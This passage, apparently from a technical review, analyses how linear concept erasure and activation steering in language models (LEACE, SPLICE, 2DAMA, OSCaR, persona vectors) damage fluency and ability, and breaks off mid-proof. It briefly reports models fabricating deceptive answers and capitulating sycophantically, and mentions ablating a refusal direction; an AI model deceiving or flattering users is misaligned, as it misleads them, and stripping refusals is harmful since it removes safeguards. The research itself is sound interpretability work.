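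Subjects such as medicine and chemistry are a harder test because they are close to biology and the unlearning methods did nothing to protect them. With WGA, the ordinary model lost about four times as much on these subjects as the separated models did. The models ranked the same way with WDR, but the differences were small. With RMU, there was no clear ranking.

Earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method, either of which could have caused the differences they found. This study kept both the same and changed only the model, which makes it the best evidence so far that overlap causes collateral damage. But separated training changes more than overlap, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. It also concentrates biology in a small set of weights, which could make forgetting easier even if the representations overlapped as much as before. The study repeated each unlearning run five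 times but trained only one model at each level of separation, so chance differences between training runs could have affected the comparison.

For linear erasure, this evidence is indirect. Unlearning retrains a model's weights and lets the model adapt, whereas a projection deletes directions from a frozen model. Biology is also a broad field of knowledge, unlike a two-valued concept such as gender. The three measures show how far apart biology and other articles lie, but the damage from a projection depends on the angle between the erased direction and the directions used for other knowledge. Two groups can lie far apart along a direction that is also used for other knowledge. A more direct test would be to apply LEACE to the same six models and measure how much worse each one does on other text.

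## Fluency and general ability after erasure across many layers

Erasing gender from up to twelve layers of a Llama model had little effect on how well it predicted ordinary text. Erasing a concept from every layer can do much more harm. In a 2023 experiment, some models edited this way predicted text worse than a simple table of token frequencies would.

### Why researchers repeat the edit at every layer

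As with directional ablation, researchers repeat an erasure across many layers because later layers can restore the concept, for example by recomputing it from nonlinear traces that a projection leaves behind. Small losses can then accumulate. If each edit weakened a useful signal by 1% and no layer restored it, 72% of the signal would remain after 32 layers and 45% after 80. Real losses may not follow this pattern, because removing the same direction twice takes away nothing new unless a layer has written to it in between. Later layers can also amplify a weakened signal, as they did with factual gender in Holstege and colleagues' experiments.

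The edits also interfere with one another. An eraser fitted to layer 20 of the unedited model no longer guarantees linear guardedness once layers 1 to 19 are edited too. Those edits change the representations that reach layer 20, and the class averages may then differ along directions the eraser doesn't remove.

### Concept scrubbing

Belrose and colleagues solved this problem in *LEACE* with concept scrubbing, which fits the erasers in order from the first layer to the last:

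1. Compute the first layer's input representations for a large labelled text.
2. Fit LEACE to these representations and their labels.
3. Apply the eraser to the representations.
4. Run the layer on the edited representations to obtain the next layer's input.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining layer, keeping one eraser per layer.

Each eraser is therefore fitted to the representations it will receive when the edited model runs. Storing the intermediate representations took up to 500 gigabytes in Belrose and colleagues' experiments. Recomputing them saves that space, but the computation grows with the square of the number of layers. According to Belrose and colleagues, INLP cannot be used this way because it removes so many dimensions that a model edited at several layers produces gibberish.

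"LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form" (2023) tested concept scrubbing by erasing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from seven models that are now old. A tagging program supplied the labels. The erasers were fitted on about 4.2 million tokens, and the damage was measured on another 4.2 million. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The last row is a baseline that predicts each token from its overall frequency and ignores the context.

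| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

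Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. Comparison with a baseline that predicts from token frequencies alone suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than the baseline after LEACE, and all seven models did worse after SAL. Missing information cannot account for this, because a model with no information about the context could still match the baseline. The frozen layers must have caused collateral damage by turning their altered inputs into misleading predictions.

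In the random-erasure control, the researchers removed random subspaces with as many dimensions as the part-of-speech subspace. The loss hardly changed, so removing that many dimensions is not harmful in itself. But the control doesn't match how much of the variation in the model's representations is removed. The random subspaces have fewer than 20 of LLaMA 7B's 4,096 dimensions, so they hold less than 0.5% of the variation on average, while the part-of-speech subspace probably holds much more.

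SAL did more damage than LEACE in every model. Belrose and colleagues point out that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate how much the models depend on parts of speech. Unlike LEACE, their version of SAL projects orthogonally and has no constant term. Without that term, it also removes the average representation's component along the erased directions. That component is the same for every token, so it carries no information about parts of speech, but later layers may still depend on it. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

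Almost every next-word prediction depends on grammar, so these results are a poor guide to how much damage erasing a narrow concept does. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applied concept scrubbing to syntax in translation models and added a control task that requires no syntax: translating single content words from English into Japanese. Performance on this task fell only slightly, but the study measured it with a linear classifier on the encoder's last layer, an easier test than having the rest of the frozen model produce a translation.

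### Projecting out a behavioural direction

Researchers usually erase only a single direction for a behaviour such as sycophancy, which removes far less of the representation than erasing parts of speech does. Erasing one direction can still reduce general ability. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that removing a refusal direction from reasoning models typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30% in relative terms.

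Erasing a direction across many layers harms fluency and general ability far more in some models than in others. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this harm in 19 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. The erasure targeted the influence of a model's own earlier answer on its answer to a different question. For example, a model that has just answered "Yes" to "Is chess a sport?" may answer differently when asked whether chess is physically demanding. The erased direction is the average difference between the representations of "Yes" and "No" as earlier answers.

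Armstrong removed this direction from every token across a band of layers, replacing each token's component along it with the average in ordinary text. This is directional ablation with a constant added back. The erasure left at most 14% of the earlier answer's influence in any model. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by at most 9% in 14 of the models, and the table shows the other five. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and "answers kept" is the share of yes/no questions, each asked on its own, to which the model still gave its original answer.

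| Model | Tokens edited | Perplexity, relative to unedited | MMLU change, points | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | All | 15.40 | −23.2 | 83% |
| | All but the first | 1.10 | −1.7 | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | All | 1.86 | −1.3 | 72% |
| | All but the first | 1.00 | +0.7 | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | All | 1.81 | −0.3 | 93% |
| | All but the first | 1.00 | −0.3 | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | All | 1.44 | −1.5 | 66% |
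| | All but the first | 1.01 | +1.3 | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | All | 1.15 | −0.8 | 30% |
| | All but the first | 1.00 | +1.3 | 91% |

Most of the rise in perplexity came from editing the first token. Many models direct a large share of their attention to that token whatever it is, and its representation contains a few extremely large numbers that act as a fixed bias. Leaving it unedited kept the rise in perplexity to 1.3% or less in every model except Gemma-2-27B, and editing the other tokens still removed most of the target effect. Skipping every token whose representation had an unusually large norm worked less well and left Gemma's perplexity at 2.61 times its original value.

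The best predictor of the damage was how closely the erased direction lined up with the main direction of variation in ordinary text, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the 19 models. This makes sense, since a direction that carries much of that variation is likely to carry other useful information too. But the explanation is incomplete. Neither the length of the first token's representation nor the distance the edit moved it predicted the damage, and nothing Armstrong measured predicted the change in MMLU.

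### Subtracting a fixed vector

Most studies of sycophancy and hallucination subtract a fixed vector instead of projecting out a direction. The vector is often a persona vector, the difference between a model's average representations when it shows a trait and when it does not. Subtraction also shifts tokens that show no sign of the trait, so the damage it causes is not a direct measure of the damage projection would cause.

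In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors at a single layer in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In five of the six combinations of model and trait, they reduced the trait to below 6% while the text's coherence score stayed above 89%. In the sixth, hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, coherence fell to 40% at the highest strength. Each result comes from a single run, and they measured MMLU only for a different method, which adds the vector during fine-tuning.

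Subtraction at several layers can be less stable. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compared places to intervene against sycophancy and found that steering several feed-forward layers often made the models incoherent or repetitive, while steering attention heads gave more stable control.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, added and subtracted vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose each strength to keep losses within 3 percentage points on three multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag), then tested the models on measures not used in that choice. The same settings lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, by 10.24 points on average and raised perplexity by 6.63%. The GSM8K loss was clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations of model,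 behaviour and sign, partly because each test had just 64 questions. The averages include vectors added to strengthen a behaviour, so they do not isolate the damage from suppression.

When Raj repeated the three multiple-choice tests on held-out questions, the protected scores still met the 3-point limit in only 44 of the 55 nonzero settings. Some of these failures may reflect small samples, because the strict criterion required a confidence bound to stay within the limit. But a setting will tend to look less damaging on the questions used to choose it.

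### Random directions and other controls

A badly damaged model may stop being sycophantic because it no longer gives sensible answers of any kind. Researchers therefore compare the effect of erasing the fitted direction with that of erasing a random one. If both change the behaviour equally, the effect probably comes from general disruption.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* reports a clear example of a specific effect. It targeted Llama-3.3-70B's tendency to ask a clarifying question instead of answering. The study fitted a direction on half of 100 prompts, tested it on the other half, and swapped the halves. Ablating the direction reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 clarifying questions, respectively, even though it changed the wording of most responses.

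Intervening on a random direction can change a model's behaviour. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, subtracted deception vectors from Llama-3.1-70B at layers 19 to 32 and counted how many fabricated answers became honest. Two fitted vectors changed 97% and 86% of them, while six random vectors changed 35% on average. The fitted vectors clearly had a specific effect, but general disturbance could account for more than a third of their apparent success, which would have gone unnoticed without the control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high strengths. One random direction is a small sample, so a good control uses several.

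Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Raj therefore used three controls:

- Random vectors had the same length as the fitted vector.
- Shuffled vectors came from the same examples, but with the two answers in each pair swapped at random.
- Disruption-matched vectors were random vectors scaled to change the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the fitted vector did.

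The fitted vectors shifted the target behaviour by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the average shift for each type of control was close to zero. The third control is the most informative because it rules out the possibility that the fitted vectors worked only by disrupting the model more.

Even a matched random vector may be too weak a control, because a direction can have a larger effect than random noise without being specific to its target. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered models with vectors meant to make them perform a particular task. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random one, but three other structured directions of equal length had larger effects, from 0.612 to 0.665. In a Llama model, by contrast, the right vector had an effect of 0.824 and none of the comparison directions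 exceeded 0.085.

Most of these controls test only whether the target effect is specific. Testing whether a loss of ability is specific also requires measuring ability after the control edit, as Belrose and colleagues did with random erasure. Armstrong's random directions left at least 75% of the earlier answer's influence in every model tested. This supports the claim about that influence but doesn't explain the rise in perplexity.

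### An ablation study of capitulation

Another control is to ablate a direction that has failed validation. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, used this control to study capitulation, a form of sycophancy in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked eight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, up to 568 trivia questions. When a model answered correctly, the user expressed doubt, cited an authority, showed distress or appealed to other people's opinions.

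For each model, the researchers took questions on which it had sometimes given in and sometimes held firm, and computed a direction by averaging the difference between its representations in the two cases. They then tested how well the direction separated the two outcomes on a question left out of the fitting, measured as the probability that a case of giving in scores higher than a case of holding firm (0.5 is chance). To pass, a direction had to reach 0.70 and beat directions fitted to shuffled labels. Only the directions for Qwen 7B, Qwen 14B and Llama 8B passed.

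One study ablated the direction at every layer in three models and tested the ablated models on held-out questions. A flip is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one. The study did not run the ablation on Qwen 14B because of a spending limit.

| Model | Validation score | Flip rate before ablation | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632, failed | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
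| Qwen 7B | 0.778, passed | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama 8B | 0.710, passed | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

Ablation reduced flips by about a quarter in Qwen 7B. The share of cases in which the model did not commit to an answer barely changed, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so it was not simply becoming evasive. Aamir and Bin Adil cite the lack of a clear effect in Qwen 1.5B as evidence that ablation does not disturb behaviour in general. This evidence is weak because the interval for Qwen 1.5B includes a fall of 4.8 points, the same as in Qwen 7B, and because ablation could be harmless in one model and disruptive in another. Ablating random directions in Qwen 7B would have been a better test.

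The comparison also cannot detect lost knowledge. Ablation affected the model's first answer as well as its second, so the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without it. This makes the flip rates comparable, but it excludes any question that ablation made the model get wrong.

In the study's ablation test, Llama 8B fell into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations, both with and without the ablation. The cause was the software that the researchers used to edit representations, since the same model looped in fewer than 1% of conversations in their standard software. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic also changed about one label in ten. An edited model should therefore be compared with an unedited one running in the same software at the same precision.

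### What perplexity and multiple-choice scores miss

Researchers usually measure perplexity on text written by people. The model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, so this test can miss errors that build up when the model writes freely. In free writing, one odd word can lead to another until the response becomes incoherent. Perplexity on the model's own output can also miss such failures, because a repetitive loop is easy to predict and often scores well, as *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) points out.

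Raj compared 288 sets of freely generated responses, each with one unsteered response and two steered in opposite directions. Twelve sets, all from Llama 3.1 8B, contained a response that was still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit. Multiple-choice tests cannot detect this failure because the model only chooses among answers it is given.

Multiple-choice tests also require little sustained reasoning. If an edit lowers the chance of getting each step of a solution right from 99% to 97%, accuracy on one-step questions would fall by 2 points, but the chance of getting ten steps right would fall from 90% to 74%. This could explain why Raj's settings lowered GSM8K scores more than the limits on the multiple-choice benchmarks would suggest.

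These tests do detect some kinds of damage. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a method for making Llama-3.3-70B more honest lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points. The method was meant to correct only tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary, but many neutral tokens fell on that side too. Perplexity and MMLU can also give conflicting results. In Armstrong's study, editing every token of Qwen3-32B raised perplexity by 81% but lowered the model's MMLU score by only 0.3 points.

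Fluency and general ability can look normal while a model's answers change. When Armstrong's edit left the first token unedited, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity by 0.3% and its MMLU score by 0.7 points, yet the model reversed its answer to 40% of the yes/no questions asked on their own. The erased direction evidently carried part of the model's general tendency to say yes or no, as well as the influence of its earlier answers.

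## Projections that protect a named signal

Researchers can extend LEACE by labelling a second signal, such as factual gender or profession, and requiring the edit to preserve it. SPLICE does this while maintaining linear guardedness. 2DAMA and OSCaR also protect the wanted signal, but they do not guarantee that they remove the unwanted one.

### How SPLICE extends LEACE

Holstege and colleagues called their method SPLICE in a June 2025 preprint and renamed it SPLINCE in the version published at NeurIPS.

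Write the edit as r(x) = Px + b again, and let Σxy be the covariance between the representation and the label to protect. SPLICE adds a second constraint to LEACE's:

PΣxz = 0 and PΣxy = Σxy.

Of the edits that satisfy both constraints, the method uses the one that changes representations least on average. For a binary label, the new constraint keeps the difference between the two class averages unchanged.

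The solution is easiest to find in the whitened space. Let a = WΣxz be the concept's direction there and c = WΣxy the label's direction. The edit must map a to zero and leave c unchanged. It should also leave directions orthogonal to both unchanged, since neither constraint applies to them and changing them would only add distortion. Every vector is a combination of a, c and these orthogonal directions, so the three requirements determine the edit completely.

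Now let w be the part of a that is at right angles to c. For one concept direction and one label direction, the result is

r(x) = x − Σxz (w·W(x − μ))/(w·w).

LEACE has the same formula with a in place of w. Both methods move a text's representation along Σxz and differ only in how far they move it. If the concept or the label has several directions, SPLICE replaces the orthogonal projection Q in LEACE's formula with an oblique one. The oblique projection keeps the concept's directions and sets to zero the label's directions and everything orthogonal to both.

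No solution exists if a and c lie on the same line, because then w is zero and the formula divides by zero. With several directions, no solution exists if the concept's subspace and the label's subspace share any direction, because a linear map cannot both delete a vector and keep it.

In noisy data, a and c are unlikely to coincide exactly, but the representation changes much more when they nearly do. If ρ is the cosine between them, the average squared change is 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large as LEACE's. This factor is 1.56 at ρ = 0.6 and 5.3 at ρ = 0.9. It resembles the amplification bound for overlapping directions, except that the angle is measured after whitening. Protecting more labels never reduces the factor and can increase it, and the larger change to the representation may damage unprotected signals.

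The two methods are identical at ρ = 0. Making the first number the protected label in the four-point example would change nothing, because LEACE already preserves its covariance.

### An example with correlated labels

SPLICE differs from LEACE in the earlier example of correlated labels, where the first coordinate is the task label, the second is the concept label, and the two agree in 90% of texts. There Σxz is (0.8, 1) and Σxy is (1, 0.8). A matrix that sends the first of these to zero and leaves the other unchanged must be

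Px = (1, 0.8) × (task − 0.8 × concept)/0.36.

The table shows texts whose task label is 1. For texts with a task label of −1, all the signs are reversed.

| Labels | Share of texts | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 90% | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| Disagree | 10% | (1, −1) | (1.8, 0) | (5, 4) |

On the common texts, a frozen unit that reads the task coordinate now receives 0.56 instead of 0.2, which is closer to the original 1 but still well short of it. On the rare texts it receives 5. The weighted average, 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5, is 1, so the covariance with the task label is back to its original value.

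Linear guardedness forces this imbalance because it requires the task coordinate to have zero covariance with the concept. The rare texts therefore have to cancel the common ones, which are nine times as numerous. The average squared change rises from 1.64 with LEACE to 4.56 with SPLICE, and almost all of it falls on the texts where the labels disagree. An input of 5 is also far outside the range on which the later layers were trained.

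### When the choice of range matters

SPLICE has the same kernel as LEACE and full-strength SAL. Holstege and colleagues' theorem about shared kernels therefore implies that a new linear classifier, trained without regularisation, makes the same predictions whichever of the three methods one uses.

If two projections P₁ and P₂ have the same kernel, then P₁P₂x = P₁x, because P₂ changes x only by a vector in that kernel and P₁ maps such vectors to zero. A classifier trained on P₂x can therefore incorporate P₁ into its weights and produce any score that a classifier trained on P₁x could. The same holds with P₁ and P₂ swapped, so both classifiers can produce the same set of scores. If the loss has a unique minimum, training leads both to the same scores.

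In the example, SPLICE's protection doesn't help a new classifier, because SPLICE's task coordinate is 2.78 times LEACE's and the classifier would use a weight 2.78 times smaller.

Regularisation breaks the equivalence because it penalises large weights. SPLICE's outputs are longer, so a classifier can get the same score from them with a weight vector less than a third as long, which makes the penalty for using the protected signal much smaller. The range also matters when a language model's later layers stay frozen, so SPLICE is worth considering in that case. It has little benefit for someone who will train an unregularised classifier on the edited representations.

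### Biographies and toxic text

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE on two classification tasks: detecting toxic text in a multilingual dataset, and identifying professions from short biographies after erasing gender. They raised the correlation between the task label and the unwanted concept in steps. SPLICE began to outperform the other erasers as the correlation became strong, which is when the formula predicts that LEACE removes most of the task signal.

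On the full set of biographies, however, SPLICE had no clear advantage. This fits the theory if profession and gender overlap only modestly there, since LEACE and SPLICE then make nearly the same edit. The sweeps are therefore weak evidence of how often the extra constraint will help on data that has not been rebalanced.

The theorem implies that if two methods share a kernel and a retrained classifier scores better after one of them, the difference must come from regularisation or imperfect training. A different regularisation penalty could shrink or widen the gap. Tests on frozen language models avoid this complication.

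### Pronouns and coreference in Llama models

For the pronoun test, Holstege and colleagues protected factual gender while erasing the stereotype. The results below show the factual multiplier, the factor by which a word's factual gender raises the odds of "he".

| Model | No erasure | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

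In Llama 3 8B, LEACE kept 69% of the factual gender effect and SPLICE kept 88%, measured in log odds, the scale the regression uses. In Llama 2 7B, SPLICE made the effect 16% stronger than in the unedited model, while LEACE weakened it by only 9%, so LEACE came closer to preserving the original effect in that model.

An overshoot is possible even when the constraint holds exactly. Suppose that a frozen unit adds the two coordinates of the correlated example, so that its output is task + concept. After SPLICE its output is

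5 × task − 4 × concept.

The unit's covariance with the task label is 1.8 before and after the edit. Before the edit, 0.8 of that came from the concept, which usually agrees with the task label. SPLICE preserves the total but removes the unit's covariance with the concept, so the task label's own contribution must grow to compensate. The unit's response to the concept also changes sign, from positive to negative.

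Something similar may have happened in Llama 2 7B if factual and stereotypical gender were correlated in the words used to fit the eraser. The two scores were uncorrelated in the test words, so a larger contribution from factual gender would appear there as a larger multiplier. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 8B fell short instead. Preserving a covariance also does not guarantee preserved behaviour, because later layers are nonlinear and the directions fitted on one set of professions may not match another set exactly.

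SPLICE also improved results on WinoBias, the coreference test, in two of the three models, but it failed in middle layers. One likely reason is that its constraints hold only at the layer where it is fitted. After an edit in the middle of the network, many nonlinear layers still process representations that may be longer or point in unfamiliar directions, and the optimisation problem does not constrain those layers' outputs.

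### Sparing dimensions in 2DAMA

Limisiewicz and colleagues protect factual gender in a cruder way. 2DAMA divides a feed-forward layer's output into orthogonal dimensions and decides for each one whether to delete it or leave it alone:

1. It collects the layer's responses to the profession prompts, and to the same prompts with factually gendered nouns.
2. It whitens the outputs and computes their covariance with each of the two gender signals.
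3. It applies a singular value decomposition to both covariances together, which yields orthogonal dimensions and the strength of each signal in every one.
4. It spares a dimension if the stereotype covariance is less than t times the factual covariance, where t is a threshold chosen in advance.
5. It builds a LEACE projection from the other dimensions and multiplies it into the layer's weights.

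One sentence in the paper reverses the rule in step 4, so that the edit would delete the dimensions dominated by factual gender, the signal it is meant to protect. The caption of the paper's plot of dimensions gives the rule as stated above, and the counts of erased dimensions and the results at different thresholds agree with that version.

The usual setting is t = 0.05, which keeps a dimension only if its factual signal is more than 20 times as strong as its stereotype signal. It deletes a dimension with a ratio of ten to one, along with all the factual gender information in that dimension. SPLICE would instead adjust the projection to keep the protected covariance.

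In the last step, Limisiewicz and colleagues assume that training brings a feed-forward layer close to the least-squares map from its inputs to its outputs. They proved that multiplying by LEACE's projection is the best erasing edit for a layer whose weights are exactly that map.

They also state a theorem about when LEACE alone would leave factual gender intact. It requires the stereotype and factual signals to be independent given the representation, and their covariances with the representation to be at right angles. However, the proof relies on whitening preserving right angles, which it generally does not do. Suppose that two coordinates each have variance 2 and covariance 1, and that their covariances with the stereotype and factual signals are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. LEACE turns the representation into (half the second coordinate, the second coordinate), which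 changes the factual covariance from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1). The covariances must instead be at right angles after whitening, as in SPLICE's case of ρ = 0.

This mistake has little practical effect on 2DAMA. Limisiewicz and colleagues think the theorem's independence assumption is unlikely to hold in real models, and they give up the theorem's guarantee. They also give up linear guardedness by sparing dimensions that still contain a little stereotypical gender.

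### How much 2DAMA rescues in English

In Llama 2 7B, factual gender had an effect of 0.311 on the pronoun before editing, 0.171 after DAMA with LEACE, and 0.187 after 2DAMA. The protection in 2DAMA therefore restored 0.016 of the 0.140 lost, or 11%. The table gives the same calculation for every model, and for the stereotype effect, which should stay low.

| Model | Factual effect with 2DAMA | Share of loss restored | Stereotype effect with 2DAMA | Share of loss restored |
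|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.187 | 11% | 0.128 | 9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.206 | 29% | 0.119 | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.209 | 30% | 0.140 | 31% |

Only Llama 2 13B shows a clear gain in selectivity. In the other two models, 2DAMA restored about as much of the stereotype effect as of the factual gender effect, and a weaker edit might have done the same. In Llama 3 8B, the factual effect was 1.9 times the stereotype effect after DAMA with LEACE but only 1.5 times after 2DAMA.

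2DAMA did slightly better on WinoBias. The gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 22.9 points in Llama 2 7B, 27.0 in Llama 2 13B and 18.7 in Llama 3 8B, each within half a point of that model's gap without the protection. So the stereotype that returned in the pronoun test did not noticeably affect coreference. The protection made little difference to general ability either. Perplexity changed by less than 0.3 in the two Llama 2 models, and accuracy on the ARC science questions changed by less than 2 points in all three models.

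### 2DAMA in translation

The choice of threshold matters more in translation, where DAMA with LEACE had widened ALMA-R's masculine–feminine gap. The table gives this gap in points, with negative numbers where feminine forms did better.

| Test | Unedited | DAMA with LEACE | 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 2DAMA, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, WinoMT | 3.7 | 10.0 | 3.3 | −10.1 |
| German, BUG | 32.5 | 33.6 | 27.8 | 28.4 |
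| Czech, WinoMT | 2.1 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 7.2 |
| Czech, BUG | 9.2 | 18.0 | 11.0 | 9.8 |

2DAMA narrowed the gap in every row except German WinoMT at t = 1, where a masculine advantage of 10 points became a feminine advantage of the same size. No single threshold suits both languages, since Czech needed the higher one and German did better on WinoMT with the lower one. The higher threshold also removed less of the Czech stereotype gap on WinoMT, which was 26.3 points before editing, 18.0 at t = 0.05 and 22.4 at t = 1.

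Protecting factual gender did not restore the general translation quality lost to the edit. From English into German, chrF was 55.4 without the protection and 54.8 or 55.4 with it, depending on the threshold. Into Czech, it was 50.1 without the protection and 49.9 or 50.4 with it. The loss of people's gender therefore probably did not cause most of the drop, since the scores did not recover along with the gender gap. Damage to the grammatical gender of objects could still be a cause, because the protected nouns all refer to people.

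Limisiewicz and colleagues also tested whether an edit fitted in one language works in another. They edited ALMA-R using prompts in English, German, Czech or all three, then measured gender in its Russian translations. The stereotype gap on WinoMT fell from 10.2 points to between 1.3 and 7.0, so the model evidently shares some of its stereotype across languages. But the masculine–feminine gap grew from 25.7 points to between 31.3 and 33.4, so the protection of factual gender apparently did not carry over to Russian.

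They recommend controlling this gap with prompts in the target language. The German results support this, with a gap of 3.3 points after German prompts and 11.1 after English ones, but in the Czech results the gap was larger after Czech prompts (14.6 points) than after English ones (7.9).

### Rotating two concepts apart with OSCaR

Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) argue in *OSCaR* that deletion, which both methods so far rely on, is too aggressive when the problem is an association between two concepts. Their example is a model, built on GloVe's fixed word embeddings, that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model assigned a 97% probability to the inference from "A matriarch sold a watch" that a woman sold a watch. After a projection removed gender from the embeddings, that probability fell to 16%.

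OSCaR (Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification) instead makes the gender and occupation directions orthogonal. It works in the plane that contains both directions and leaves everything outside that plane unchanged. One direction stays fixed, the other rotates until the two are at right angles, and every other word vector in the plane rotates by an intermediate amount.

OSCaR is not a linear map, because the amount it rotates a vector depends on where the vector lies. Suppose gender is fixed and occupation lies 60 degrees away. OSCaR then turns occupation by 30 degrees. A vector halfway between them turns by 15 degrees, from 30 to 45. A vector at 120 degrees also turns by 15, and one that points along gender doesn't move. Dev and colleagues did the reverse in their experiments, fixing occupation and rotating gender.

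OSCaR keeps the gender direction in the embeddings, so "matriarch" can still be close to "woman". Dev and colleagues measured how well such meanings were retained, using about 47,000 sentence pairs in which one sentence follows from the other and another 47,000 in which the two contradict each other. They report that OSCaR reduced stereotypes about as well as projection did and kept more of the valid associations. Unlike the original debiasing method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, OSCaR needs no list of words to exempt.

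In exchange, OSCaR gives up the guarantee that gender information is removed. Rotation preserves the length of every vector and keeps different vectors distinct, so the edit can be undone exactly and no information about gender is lost. Making the two average directions orthogonal also does not make each occupation neutral. In the example, the vector that ends up at 45 degrees still has a large gender component. *VERB* (2021), in describing several debiasing methods, notes that OSCaR makes the concepts orthogonal as a whole but does not remove every possible way to find an association between them.

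That may be acceptable for someone who wants "engineer" to stop implying "man" and doesn't need to hide gender. Holstege and colleagues' earlier method similarly keeps task features even if they still reveal the unwanted concept. That trade-off would be the wrong choice for a CV-screening program that must not be able to recover an applicant's gender. For that use, SPLICE at least rules out recovery by a linear classifier on the data used to fit it.

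Dev and colleagues chose a rotation that is differentiable almost everywhere so that developers could build it into a contextual model and fine-tune the two together. Fine-tuning could let the later layers adapt to the rotated vectors. In a frozen language model, those layers would have to process the rotated vectors with their original weights, and the evidence from static embeddings does not show how well that would work.

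## How much to erase: strength, layers and damage budgets

Besides choosing a better projection, researchers can limit damage by erasing less. An edit can remove only part of a component, act in fewer layers, or leave most texts unchanged. Each option preserves some useful information, but usually some of the target concept too.

### Erasing part of a direction

Partial erasure of a direction v multiplies each representation by I − a vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and a is the strength of the edit. This subtracts the fraction a of the component along v, so a = 1 is the full orthogonal projection.

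The target direction shrinks to length 1 − a and loses 1 − (1 − a)² of its squared length. A useful direction u with cosine r to v becomes u − arv, whose squared length is

1 − 2ar² + a²r² = 1 − r²[1 − (1 − a)²].

So u loses r² times the share that v loses. The table gives both losses for r = 0.6.

| Strength a | Squared length lost by v | Squared length lost by u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 16% |
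| 0.5 | 75% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 34% |
| 1 | 100% | 36% |

Lowering the strength reduces the damage, but u still falls by 0.36 points for each percentage point removed from the target. Only a different direction or an oblique projection can change that ratio.

This result is only about length and does not predict behaviour. Suppose that a later unit produces the unwanted behaviour only if its reading along v is above 60% of its usual value, and that a useful unit needs at least 70% of its usual reading along u. At a = 0.5 the readings fall to 50% and 82%, so the behaviour stops and the useful unit still works. At a = 1 the useful unit's reading falls to 64% and it fails. With other thresholds, half strength could damage the useful unit and leave the behaviour in place. Researchers therefore have to test the model to find the best strength.

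Partial erasure also does not protect against a new classifier. It multiplies the component along v by 1 − a, which a linear classifier can undo by dividing by 1 − a. If retrained without regularisation, the classifier therefore predicts the concept as well as it did before the edit. Any benefit comes from the edit's effect on frozen layers, which cannot make that correction.

### The limit on perfect erasure

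Some losses are unavoidable with any eraser. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) studied erasure that hides a concept from every possible classifier, including nonlinear ones. If X is the original representation, A the concept and Z the edited representation, perfect erasure means that the mutual information I(Z; A) is zero. They proved that Z can then carry at most H(X|A) bits about X, where H(X|A) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about X that remains once A is known.

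The proof is short. The eraser computes Z from X alone, so

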